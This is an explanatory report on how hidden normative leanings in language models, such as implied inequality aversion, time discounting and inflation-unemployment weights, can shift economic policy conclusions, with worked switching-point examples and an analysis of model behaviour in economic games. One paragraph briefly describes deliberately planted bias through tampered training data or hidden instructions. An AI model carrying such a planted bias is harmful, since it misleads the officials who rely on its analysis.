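# Validating language models with hidden normative leanings for use in economic policy analysis

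## What is a normative leaning in a language model, and how could it enter policy analysis?

A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. Central banks, financial regulators and finance ministries use language models to summarise documents, classify statements and draft briefs. In experiments, many of these models behave as if they had preferences about economic outcomes. For example, *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple games about dividing money. Such a tendency can enter a policy analysis without anyone choosing it.

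Suppose an economist in a finance ministry has to compare two ways of helping households through a rise in energy prices. A cut in energy tax would leave households 1,000 million euros better off in total. A payment that shrinks as income rises would leave them 900 million better off, with most of the money going to the poorer half. The economist pastes both costings into a language model and asks for a one-page comparison. The draft reports every figure correctly and recommends the payment on the ground that it protects vulnerable households. That may well be the better policy, but recommending it requires a judgement that the more equal result is worth 100 million euros, and nobody in the ministry made that judgement. Neither the minister nor the economist specified how much weight to give equality, and the draft doesn't state a weight either.

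One such draft proves little, but a model has a normative leaning if its drafts repeatedly favour the more equal option across different policies and wordings. A normative leaning is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs to favour some outcomes or groups over others where facts alone do not settle the choice. A leaning can also affect how the model weighs the present against the future, jobs against price stability, or borrowers against savers.

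### How training leaves a leaning

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a forum, describes the mechanism in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The model converts words into arrays of numbers, relates each word to the others around it, and uses the result to compute which word is likely to come next. It adds a word and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An economist cannot look up and change a "weight on poorer households" in this procedure, because any weight the outputs imply is spread across the model's many parameters.

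Developers set those parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and its parameters are adjusted to predict each next word. To predict well, it has to reproduce what writers usually say in a given context. If most published commentary on energy relief praises targeted payments, the model becomes likely to continue a sentence about them with approval. People who publish a great deal, and who publish in English, supply far more of the text than people who do not, so the writers are not a representative sample of the public.

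The next stage of training uses human feedback. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Raters tend to reward answers that sound considerate and careful. In everyday conversations, they approved answers that sided with the person in difficulty, and the model can carry that habit over to a costing memo even if no rater ever saw a question about tax.

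Developers also write documents describing how a model should behave and use them in training. They place shorter instructions before the user's prompt, usually where the user does not see them. An instruction to treat people fairly and look after the vulnerable is sensible for a general assistant, but in the energy case it could work like a distributional weight. A developer can also change such instructions overnight without renaming the model.

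An institution may add a further layer by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further towards a chosen behaviour. BIS staff retrained open models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers. According to BIS, accuracy in parsing monetary terminology rose from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. But central bankers' speeches also contain their views on how much inflation to tolerate for the sake of employment, and an accuracy score would not show whether the model had learned those views along with the vocabulary.

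Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each training stage contributes to a particular leaning, because the stages all change the same parameters and commercial developers disclose little about their training texts or raters.

### Errors, discrimination and planted bias

Institutions already have names and controls for several other faults in models, and a normative leaning is easy to file under the wrong one.

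A factual error is a statement that the evidence contradicts. Language models sometimes produce confident false statements, called hallucinations, which an analyst can catch by checking figures against the data. The energy case contains no such errors, so better sources and arithmetic would not change the recommendation.

Discrimination concerns how a system treats individuals. For example, a lender's model might reject one applicant and accept another who differs only in sex or ethnic origin. Testers look for discrimination by comparing decisions across people. A policy memo weighs broad groups and outcomes against each other, so no rejected applicant can complain and testers have no individual decisions to compare. A model could pass every test of equal treatment and still implicitly put a heavy weight on equality of income, or none at all.

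A bias is planted when someone deliberately tampers with a model's training data, parameters or hidden instructions so that its answers serve a purpose, such as recommending a supplier. The outputs could look the same as those from a leaning that arose by accident, and a test of outputs might detect either, but a planted bias calls for a security investigation. An intermediate case is a developer who deliberately trains a model to be considerate, without thinking about fiscal policy, and that trait then has an unintended effect on the ministry's memo.

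In some cases, the boundary between a normative leaning and a factual error is less clear. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, found that a model overreacted to food prices much as people do when they judge inflation. This is a mistake if the model is used to measure inflation, but a success if it is used to imitate households. They point out that outputs may match the human benchmark or the official statistics but not both, so the right comparison depends on the purpose of the analysis.

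A leaning is hidden when the model's answer does not state it, the user did not choose it, and a single output does not reveal it. The term does not imply that the model or its developer is concealing anything. The last condition causes the most trouble in practice. Answers vary from run to run because the software draws each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. An economist with one draft cannot tell a stable tendency from a chance result, or from a defensible judgement that a colleague might have made. Asking the model whether it favours equality does not settle the matter, because the reply is also generated text and may not match what the model does when it compares options.

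### The routes into an analysis

A model's leaning may shape the analysis well before the recommendation at the end of the memo, which is the obvious place to look for it.

A normative leaning can enter policy analysis through the search for evidence. If an economist asks for the main studies on energy relief, the model might return six out of perhaps sixty. If five of them deal with hardship and one with the incentive to save energy, every later step starts from that mix. Many institutions now restrict a model to approved documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component picks passages from a chosen collection and the model answers from them. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, March 2026) recommended the method for its accuracy and because users can trace an answer to its sources. The method does help with false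 statements, but a list of sources shows only what the search retrieved, so the reader never learns about the studies it left out.

Summarising raises a similar but milder difficulty. When a model reduces a forty-page evaluation to two hundred words, a normative leaning could affect which finding comes first and which caveats are left out. A reviewer could compare the summary with the original, but few will, because the summary is meant to save them from reading the full evaluation.

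The analysis then needs a baseline. Both energy policies look generous compared with no relief, but the new payment may add little compared with last year's scheme, which perhaps already paid poorer households. A memo normally includes the baseline used but seldom the alternatives. Chains of AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with some autonomy, can make such choices even earlier. Araujo and colleagues, drawing on work at the Bank of Thailand and the European Central Bank, describe a workflow for data queries in which software rewrites a question about inflation "last year" as one about 2024 and splits it by country before fetching any figures. This is harmless for an inflation rate, but a question about whether poor households have become worse off has no single correct rewriting, because it requires a measure and a starting year.

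Economists also use language models to turn text into numbers, commonly by scoring central bank statements as hawkish (favouring higher interest rates to contain inflation) or dovish (favouring lower rates to support jobs and growth). The model scores each statement relative to some notion of neutral. If that notion is slightly dovish, the model will score an evenly balanced statement as hawkish and shift every other score in the same direction. A check that only correlates the scores with human coding would miss this, since a constant shift leaves a correlation unchanged. The scores may then be used in further analysis. BIS describes language models that convert financial news and interviews into sentiment scores, which are used to estimate current GDP and the probability of recession. By that stage, the leaning is part of a dataset, and the prompt that produced the scores may no longer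 be available.

A more recent idea is to simulate households. Anesti and her co-authors at the Bank of England gave GPT-3.5-turbo invented personas that matched respondents to the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey by age, income, housing and region. They added recent price changes, such as food inflation of 17% and energy inflation of about 88%, and asked it to choose from the survey's list of answers. They picked this model because its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation, so it could not simply recall what happened. In aggregate, the answers tracked the survey and official statistics at short horizons, but the match for individuals was weak and partly unstable. The researchers concluded that the model lacked a consistent picture of consumer price inflation. The model is several generations old and the exercise was research, so the results are weak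 evidence about current systems. But if a ministry simulated the public's reaction to the two energy policies in this way, the model's own leaning would be reported as public opinion.

An implicit weight acts most directly when the model ranks the options. A prompt may ask for scores on cost, fairness and ease of delivery, and the model will put them in a table, but the table may not show how the scores combine to determine the order of the options. A leaning can also enter in the last stage, drafting, where the model can describe 100 million euros as "a modest cost" or "a substantial loss".

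A leaning is easiest to detect when the model drafts text, because senior staff can see the wording and are used to arguing over it. It is hardest to detect when the model selects evidence or codes text, because the discarded evidence is absent and the coding judgements appear as statistics. A review of only the final memo will therefore tend to catch the leaning that mattered least. Small leanings at several steps can also add up, since a model that selected the evidence will then rank the options based on it.

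### What central banks and ministries use the models for

Central banks already use generative AI widely, though mostly for tasks not directly tied to policy decisions. In *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) surveyed central banks in 60 jurisdictions in autumn 2024. Of these banks, 88% already used generative AI, mainly to produce text and code and to extract, summarise, translate or draft documents. Only about a quarter of AI applications had reached full-scale use. The banks expected more from AI in cyber security, statistics and research than in monetary policy.

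Those figures are two years old, and later surveys suggest that AI use has grown. Central Banking, a trade publication, reported in *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) that about 74% of 35 supervisory authorities used AI, up from 24% a year earlier, most often for summarising. In its *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, economics departments scored AI's effect on their work at three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. Risk departments lag somewhat. According to *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*, 39.6% of 48 respondents used no AI, and the rest used it mostly for research, drafting and transcription.

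A survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, found that more than 60% of its central bank respondents had no AI tools supporting core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. This is compatible with the earlier survey results, since a bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot can report using AI without using it for core operations. All these surveys also count "AI" broadly, including some older machine learning that involves no language model.

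Araujo and colleagues give the examples of a sentiment index for financial news at the National Bank of Romania, an internal document classifier at the Bundesbank, and a system at the Federal Reserve Board that extracts information from banks' reports. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve Board published Vilán's note *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally* (2026), which draws on evidence from language models alongside semi-structural economic models. As in the energy case, these projects involve selecting, summarising and coding material, the upstream steps where a leaning is hardest to see.

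Evidence on finance ministries is thinner. Leaders interviewed for Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* all said their departments had at least begun to experiment with AI, many of them on generic office tasks, and nearly all cited data and security barriers. The Australian Treasury has approved Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat for its staff, according to ANU Cybernetics' copy of its transparency statement. OECD's *AI in Government* reports that Brazil's National Treasury uses AI to classify government spending and has cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8, though the software may not be a language model.

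AI systems that recommend a course of action are still mostly a proposal. The OECD treats them as untapped potential for finance ministries. The BIS expected "copilots" that assist staff in the near term and, in the medium term, agents that could take over narrowly defined tasks. None of these surveys lists ranking policy options as a leading use. Officials may still be using models for this, since much use goes unrecorded. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (September 2026), which covers 60 economies, attributes 44% of governments' internal AI use to individual officials doing ad hoc tasks. That category would include an economist who asks a chatbot to compare two costings.

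The same few developers supply many institutions. Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* news page reports a BIS finding that OpenAI's models are the most popular among central banks. If a widely used model has a normative leaning, analyses in several countries may lean the same way, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Financial institutions use model risk management, an established set of policies and checks, to limit harm from models that are wrong or that people use wrongly. Validation is the independent work, within that system, of establishing whether a model is fit for a stated use. The stated use matters a great deal for language models because the same product can summarise a consultation and rank tax options. Evidence that it summarises well does not show that it ranks tax options well. An ad hoc chat has no stated use for a validator to test.

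## How far can an unstated value judgement change a policy conclusion?

A normative leaning affects a decision only if it changes the recommendation. Many policy calculations contain a value parameter, a number that expresses a value judgement, such as the weight on poorer households. Economists can vary that number while keeping every fact fixed and see where the preferred option changes. The switching point is the number at which two options come out equal. If a leaning moves the implied number across it, the conclusion reverses.

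### Gains to the poor, costs to the rich

A simple cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses in money, whoever receives them. Some analysts first multiply each gain or loss by a distributional weight:

weight = (median income / household income)^ε

Median income is the income of the household in the middle of the distribution. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures inequality aversion, the willingness to give up some total gain for a more equal distribution. At ε = 0 every weight is 1, so a euro counts the same for everyone. As ε rises, a euro counts more for a poor household and less for a rich one.

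Suppose a policy gives 60 million euros to households at half the median income and imposes a cost of 100 million on households at twice the median. Without weights, the policy has a net loss of 40 million. At ε = 1.4, the poorer households have a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.64, and the richer ones 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38. The weighted gain is then 158 million and the weighted cost 38 million, for a net gain of about 120 million. The gain and cost are equal when 60 × 2^ε = 100 × 0.5^ε, which gives ε ≈ 0.37.

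The choice between the energy tax cut and the targeted payment could involve the same trade-off. Suppose the payment left poorer households 150 million better off than the tax cut would, and richer households 250 million worse off. With the same two income levels, the switching point would again be 0.37. A draft that recommends the payment on grounds of fairness therefore implies an ε above 0.37.

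These weights follow from a welfare function that Tony Atkinson proposed in 1970. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains that Atkinson wanted to make the value judgements behind a measure of inequality explicit. He imagined an independent judge who scores a distribution by averaging y^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over all incomes y, or the logarithm of y when ε = 1. An extra euro for someone with income y adds y^(−ε) to the sum from which the average is calculated. The distributional weight is y^(−ε) divided by the same expression for the median household.

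Atkinson also offered a way to get a feel for ε. The judge carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket and has to decide how large a leak to accept. If the first person has twice the income of the second, a judge with ε = 1 accepts a loss of 50 cents in the dollar, and a judge with ε = 0.2 accepts only 13. The illustrative policy is a bucket of this kind, since it takes 100 from households with four times the recipients' income and delivers 60. Changing the leak moves the switching point a long way:

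| Amount reaching poorer households per 100 taken from richer ones | Switching point for ε |
|---|---|
| 95 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.16 |

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cites values from 1.0 to 1.5 for how fast an extra pound loses value as people grow richer, which analysts often use for ε. Anywhere in that range, the policy that delivers 5 fails and the one that delivers 60 passes easily, so the main dispute about the latter is whether to use weights at all. The policy that delivers 25 breaks even at 1.0 and passes at 1.5.

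That dispute is partly about facts. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) separates the claim that an extra euro does more for a poor person's welfare than for a rich person's from a concern for how welfare itself is distributed. Both are reasons for weighting, but it recommends weights only for the first. A single ε can mix the two, so a high value might reflect a belief about how money affects welfare or a moral view about equality.

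Critics object to the formula as well as to the values people put in it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4*, a comment on US guidance for regulators, warned that weights look scientific when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". Equitable Growth (2025), a US research organisation, notes that the weights become very high at very low incomes. At ε = 1.4, a household on a tenth of the median income would have a weight of 25. But an unweighted sum also contains a value judgement, because it sets ε at 0. A published formula at least lets readers change the exponent, which they cannot do with a paragraph of generated prose.

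Familiar statistics carry weights too. The Gini index is the usual measure of inequality in public debate, and Creedy points out that it corresponds to a welfare function that weights incomes by rank. The highest income has a weight of 1 and the lowest a weight equal to the number of people. A language model that answers a question about inequality with the Gini index therefore uses those weights, usually without mentioning them.

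### A benefit fifty years away

To compare amounts at different dates, economists convert each one to a present value:

present value = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the future benefit, t the number of years until it arrives and r the annual discount rate. A benefit of 100 million in 50 years is worth about 37 million today at 2% a year and 3.4 million at 7%. Suppose a sea wall costs 10 million now and prevents 100 million of damage in 50 years. Its benefit exceeds its cost only at discount rates below about 4.7%, so it is worth building at 2% but not at 7%.

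The discount factor, the value today of one unit received a year later, is 0.98 at the lower rate and 0.93 at the higher. Over 50 years, this small yearly difference compounds into an elevenfold difference in present value, so even a slight error in measuring a model's patience could matter a great deal for long-lived projects.

The theory behind the rate goes back to Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, where the Cambridge mathematician worked out how much of its income a nation should save. Under the best plan, a pound spent today brings the same benefit as a pound invested at interest and spent later. For that to hold, the benefit of an extra pound, called its marginal utility, has to fall each year by the interest rate minus the rate at which the nation discounts future wellbeing. Marginal utility also falls as people grow richer. If it drops by η per cent for each 1%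 rise in consumption, and consumption grows by g per cent a year, it falls by ηg per cent a year. Setting the two expressions equal gives what economists now call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Delta (δ) is the pure rate of time preference, or how much less wellbeing counts merely because it comes later. It is ethical, except for any part that allows for the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit. Growth in consumption per head (g) is empirical, although over 50 years it has to be forecast. Eta (η) sets how much less a pound counts when it goes to a richer generation. It is mostly ethical, but studies of how people behave also provide evidence about it.

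Suppose two analysts both expect growth of 2% a year. The first sets δ at 0 and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 2%. The second sets δ at 3% and η at 2, which gives 7%. They can disagree about building the sea wall even if they agree on its cost and the damage it prevents.

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", though he also worked through the case in which people do it. He insisted that discounting utility differs from discounting money. Someone who expects to be richer next year may prefer 100 euros now to 103 then without caring any less about next year. So a language model's preference for earlier money does not by itself reveal its implied δ.

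These terms were central to a 2006 dispute over climate policy. The Stern Review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government, called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It set δ at 0.1% a year and η at 1. With the review's projected growth of 1.3%, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had long reached a milder conclusion with DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, in which δ starts at 3% and declines to about 1% over 300 years.

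Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested whether the ethical terms explained the gap. With his usual settings, the best carbon price for 2005 in DICE was about $17 per ton of carbon. When he changed only δ, to 0.1%, the price rose to $159. He also described a hypothetical climate problem that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Under the Review's assumptions, removing it would justify a single payment today of 15% of world consumption.

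Values did not account for the whole difference. The Review's carbon price was $311, about twice what DICE produced with the Review's δ, and Nordhaus could not explain the rest because the two climate models differed. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, reported that combining the low δ with a more alarming worst case in DICE would raise the price to $400. Facts about distant catastrophes strongly affect the result when the future counts almost as much as the present. Still, he concluded that the call for immediate action came more from the Review's views on fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate.

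Nordhaus and Dasgupta disagreed about which term was wrong. Nordhaus wanted δ and η to match observed returns and growth. If capital earns 5% and consumption grows by 2%, then η = 1 requires a δ of 3%, while a δ of 0 requires η = 2.5. The Review argued that only the chance of extinction justifies giving later generations less weight, whatever the market return. Dasgupta had little problem with the Review's δ but thought its η was far too low. He calculated that in a simple economy where investment earns 4%, the Review's two values would oblige people to save 97.5% of national income. He wanted the Review to show how its advice changed with η, and he thought a higher value could strengthen or weaken the case for action, depending on how bad the worst outcomes might be.

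Nordhaus also ran DICE with δ at 0.1% and η at 2.25, which fitted the observed data. The carbon price was just under $20, close to his original result. *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) therefore attributes Stern's conclusions to the near-zero time discount rate in combination with a specific utility function. Testing only a language model's time discount rate could likewise give the wrong idea of its policy advice. A model could weigh future people almost equally with present ones and still recommend little climate action, because its answers also imply a strong reluctance to make people today give up income for the benefit of a richer future.

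### Inflation against unemployment

Central banks face a trade-off within a few years. In a simple model from a Federal Reserve staff paper, setting the interest rate above its neutral level pushes unemployment up, and setting it lower brings unemployment down. Economists often score the results with a loss function, in which a lower number is better:

loss = (inflation gap)² + λ(unemployment gap)²

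The inflation gap is inflation minus the central bank's target. The unemployment gap is unemployment minus the rate that the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the unemployment gap counts relative to the inflation gap. Squaring the gaps makes one large miss worse than two misses half its size. It also treats misses of the same size in either direction as equally bad, which is a further value judgement.

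Suppose a central bank's inflation target is 2% and the sustainable unemployment rate is 4.5%. If the bank holds its interest rate, inflation will be 3% and unemployment 4.5%, so the loss is 1² = 1. If it raises the rate, inflation will be 2% and unemployment 6%, so the loss is λ × 1.5², or 2.25λ, where λ is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. The two losses are equal at λ = 1/2.25, about 0.44. The bank should raise the rate if λ is below that value and hold if it is above.

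Suppose two language models produce exactly these forecasts. One writes as if λ were 0.25 and recommends raising the rate, since 0.56 is a smaller loss than 1. The other writes as if λ were 1 and recommends holding, since 1 is smaller than 2.25. A validator who compares their forecasts with later inflation and unemployment will give them the same score, however much data is collected, because the forecasts don't depend on λ. In practice, models that are equally accurate on average may make different errors, so opposite advice could still come from a disagreement about facts. To isolate the leaning, the validator has to give both models the same forecasts and ask only which policy they recommend.

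Some economists derive λ from a model of how inflation and idle resources harm households, rather than treating it purely as a matter of taste, but their answers vary widely. Earlier theory often implied a small weight on economic activity. *Designing a simple loss mandate for the Fed* found, using a standard model of the US economy, that the output gap (the shortfall or excess of production) should count at least as much as inflation. The weight on the output gap cannot directly replace λ in the example, because the units differ. If one point of unemployment goes with a two-point shortfall in output, a weight of 0.25 on the squared output gap is equivalent to a weight of 1 on the squared unemployment gap.

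### When a leaning would not matter

Some conclusions hold under any reasonable weights. A policy that gave 60 million to poorer households and 10 million to richer ones, at no cost to anyone, would pass at every ε. Atkinson proved a similar result for comparisons between countries. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. If two countries' curves do not cross, Atkinson's measure ranks their inequality the same way at every ε. Creedy adds that in practice the curves cross more often than not, and that Atkinson's own ranking of countries changed substantially as ε rose.

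A leaning also has less effect when the institution's own software applies a fixed ε and discount rate, because a language model that only describes the output cannot change the result. A model that supplies the inputs can still affect it, for example by proposing a 40-year horizon for the sea wall, which removes the entire benefit whatever the discount rate. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* guards against one hidden choice by having British analysts rerun very long appraisals with pure time preference set to zero.

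Finally, the switching point may be so far away that no plausible leaning would reach it. Judging that distance means allowing for uncertain facts. If the cost to richer households in the first example were anywhere between 80 and 120 million, the switching point would be between 0.21 and 0.50. A model whose choices imply an ε of 1.2 is well above that range, while one at 0.4 could give either answer. When the analysis has to produce a number, such as a carbon price, however, every change in a value parameter changes the answer.

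## What do economic games reveal about models' inequality aversion and patience?

A switching point helps a ministry only if the ministry knows which side of it a model falls on. Economists infer where people fall from their choices in simple games, and call the result a revealed preference. Cook and colleagues, most of whom work in the Federal Reserve System, applied this method to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, AllenAI and Meta. Eight are small, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, while Meta's two Llama 4 models have about 109 and 400 billion. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because others could not easily replicate the results.

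### Dividing a pot of money

In the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, B gets that share and A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything. B cannot punish a low offer, so a Player A who cares only about money offers nothing. In the better-known ultimatum game, both players get nothing if B refuses, so even a selfish Player A may make a decent offer for fear of refusal, a motive the dictator game removes.

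The control was the "pie game," in which A divides the pot and B chooses which part to take. Even a selfish A splits evenly, since B will take the larger part. Eight models gave just under 120 answers each, and nearly all the answers were close to half. Mistral Small 3.1 was furthest from half, averaging near 0.6 in one version. The models could evidently read a prompt about dividing money and return a sensible number. But the control is a weak test of understanding, because a model that answered "half" to every question would pass it.

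Each model then gave 120 answers to the dictator game, with pots of different sizes and in three roles. In one version the model divides the pot between itself and the user. In another it reads about two players and takes the part of Player A. In the third it advises Player A. The average share offered to the other side, estimated for answers without a stated reason, was as follows:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing against the user | Playing as Player A |
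|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

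As Player A, eight of the ten models gave away between 44% and 54% of the pot. Google's Gemma 3 never gave anything, and Llama 4 Maverick gave a noticeable share only when the user was the recipient. The size of the pot made almost no difference for any model.

Some models' explanations suggest that some of the even splits could reflect confusion with the textbook ultimatum game rather than fairness, though such explanations are weak evidence. Phi 4 justified an offer of 0.4 partly on the ground that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but in the dictator game a refusal leaves Player A better off. Gemma 3 confused the two games in the same way when it defended its offer of zero by saying it expected the other player to take something rather than nothing.

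In the ultimatum game, too, a generous offer doesn't establish that a model puts weight on the other player's income. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the stakes and told models that their opponent was either a human or an AI. Some models maximised their own payoff and others chose much as people do. A third pattern, which the paper calls altruistic, was to make very high offers. The Becker Friedman Institute's brief on the paper, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), reports that these offers gave away considerably more than half. Yet the models' reasoning linked the high offers to the risk of refusal.

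### Advice to somebody else

An economist who asks a model to compare two energy policies is using it as an adviser. The model gets no energy relief and pays no tax, so the column for advising Player A is closest to policy work. That column also differs most from the others. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models gave away about half the pot when they played as Player A, but advised Player A to give away almost nothing. A validator who tested only how these models play would overestimate how much they favour equality as advisers.

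Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommended giving away slightly more than half of Player A's money. In the adviser prompt, Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points", so the right advice is to offer nothing, which requires no value judgement. A ministry that asks for the cheapest way to meet a target might likewise get a more even-handed one instead. The cause could be a leaning or a misreading of the rules, but either way the advice would be wrong for the stated purpose.

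The low offers are only partly reassuring, because the adviser prompt changes the role and also states a goal, which the two playing prompts don't. Either change could have caused the drop in Scout's offers. Requests in policy work often leave the goal open, as the one about energy relief did. A model that follows a clear instruction to maximise points may still apply its own weights when an economist asks only for "a comparison". Separating the two effects would require an adviser prompt with no stated goal and a playing prompt with one.

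### From offers to a parameter

To turn offers into a number, Cook and her co-authors used a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It assumes that people care about their own payoff and also dislike gaps between their payoff and someone else's. For a player who offers a share p of the pot:

value = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what the player keeps. The second applies only if the player ends up with more than the other side, and α (alpha) sets how much that gap hurts. The third applies only if the player ends up with less, and β (beta) sets how much that hurts. The best offer follows from two lines of algebra:

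- For p below one half, value = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p, which rises with p only if α is above 0.5.
- For p above one half, value = (1 + β) − (1 + 2β)p, which falls as p rises, provided β is not negative.

The best offer is therefore half the pot if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In its exact form, the model never predicts an offer of 0.3, although Phi 4 Reasoning averaged about that as an adviser. To allow for such offers, the researchers used a random-utility model, which adds chance variation to the value of each offer. The probability of an offer is then proportional to exp(value/λ), where λ sets the amount of noise. They allowed offers in steps of a tenth and estimated the α, β and λ that made the observed offers most likely. With the estimates for Phi 4, the formula predicts an even split about 42% of the time, an offer of 0.4 about 22% of the time and an offer of nothing about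 2% of the time.

The published estimates are natural logarithms, which are easy to misread as the parameters themselves. The table converts them:

| Model | Published log of α | α | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.755 | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Phi 4 | 0.394 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.423 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.490 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
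| Mistral v0.3 | 0.596 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.705 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.840 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.950 | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.303 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |

Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied, which leaves nothing to estimate. Scout's estimate is very imprecise. Every model in the table except Maverick has an α above 0.5.

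Cook and colleagues concluded that the models are more averse to inequality than people are. They compared the models' α with a human average of about 0.42, but that average appears to belong to the other parameter. Fehr and Schmidt used α for the dislike of being behind (envy) and β for the dislike of being ahead (guilt), and the Federal Reserve paper swaps the letters. Its human figures come from Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which kept the usual labels. That study pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles and found averages of 0.43 for envy and 0.29 for guilt. Later that year, Nunnari and Pozzi extended the work to 289 estimates in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* and found averages of 0.47 and 0.33. Phi 4's 1.48 should therefore be compared with the human average for guilt, about 0.3, which widens the gap.

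However, the size of the gap deserves little trust. A player with an α above 1 would destroy their own money to reduce their lead over the other player. With Phi 4's α of 1.48, a player who throws away one euro loses that euro but gains the equivalent of 1.48 euros from the smaller lead. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values for guilt as implausible, yet eight of the nine models in the table have them.

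Part of the problem is that the game has a fixed pot. B receives whatever A gives up, so A's payoff and the gap between the players' payoffs always move together. The probability of each offer therefore depends only on two ratios, (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, which cannot determine the three unknowns α, β and λ. For Phi 4, an α of 0.81 with a β of 0.24 and a λ of 0.10 predicts the same pattern of offers as the published values. The offers do show whether α is above or below 0.5, because that decides whether they cluster at half or at zero, but they cannot show that OLMo 2 is more averse to inequality than Phi 4, or that either is five times as averse as a person.

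An α above 0.5 is also less unusual than the human averages suggest. To match earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people had a guilt parameter of 0.6, which is enough for an even split, and that the other 60% had 0.25 or less. By those figures, a model that always splits evenly acts like a large minority of people. An institution that used it to simulate a whole population would leave out the selfish majority.

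None of these numbers can replace ε, the exponent in the formula for distributional weights, because that formula describes an impartial judge, while the Fehr–Schmidt model describes someone with a stake in the outcome. In the dictator game, the pot is also the same size however it is split, so a model's offers can't show how much total gain it would give up for equality.

### Waiting for a better job

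To measure patience, the same researchers used the job search model that the economist John McCall published in 1970. An unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer each day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it, collect the benefit and see another offer the next day. The worker knows the average offer and how widely offers vary. Each day, the worker also has a small chance of dying, which ends all income.

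The best plan is to set a reservation wage, the lowest wage worth accepting, and take the first offer above it. Patient workers set it higher, because they lose less by waiting. Leaving out the chance of death, the reservation wage R satisfies

R = (1 − d) × benefit + d × average of max(next offer, R)

where d is the discount factor, here for one day instead of one year. Suppose the benefit is 100 a day and tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be 100 or 300. A worker with d = 0.5 should accept anything above 167, and one with d = 0.9 should hold out for 264. An observer who sees where a worker switches from refusing to accepting can run the calculation backwards and recover d.

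The researchers did this with language models, but first checked whether each model had a switching point. They showed it a range of wages under the same conditions and asked for a yes or no each time. They then tested statistically whether the answers were better described by a single acceptance rate or by a lower rate below some wage and a higher rate above it. The second description had to fit better, and the model had to reject more than half the offers below that wage and accept more than half above it. Finally, some discount factor had to explain the switching point. Often none did, because the model would accept a wage below the unemployment benefit, which is a bad choice for any worker, however impatient.

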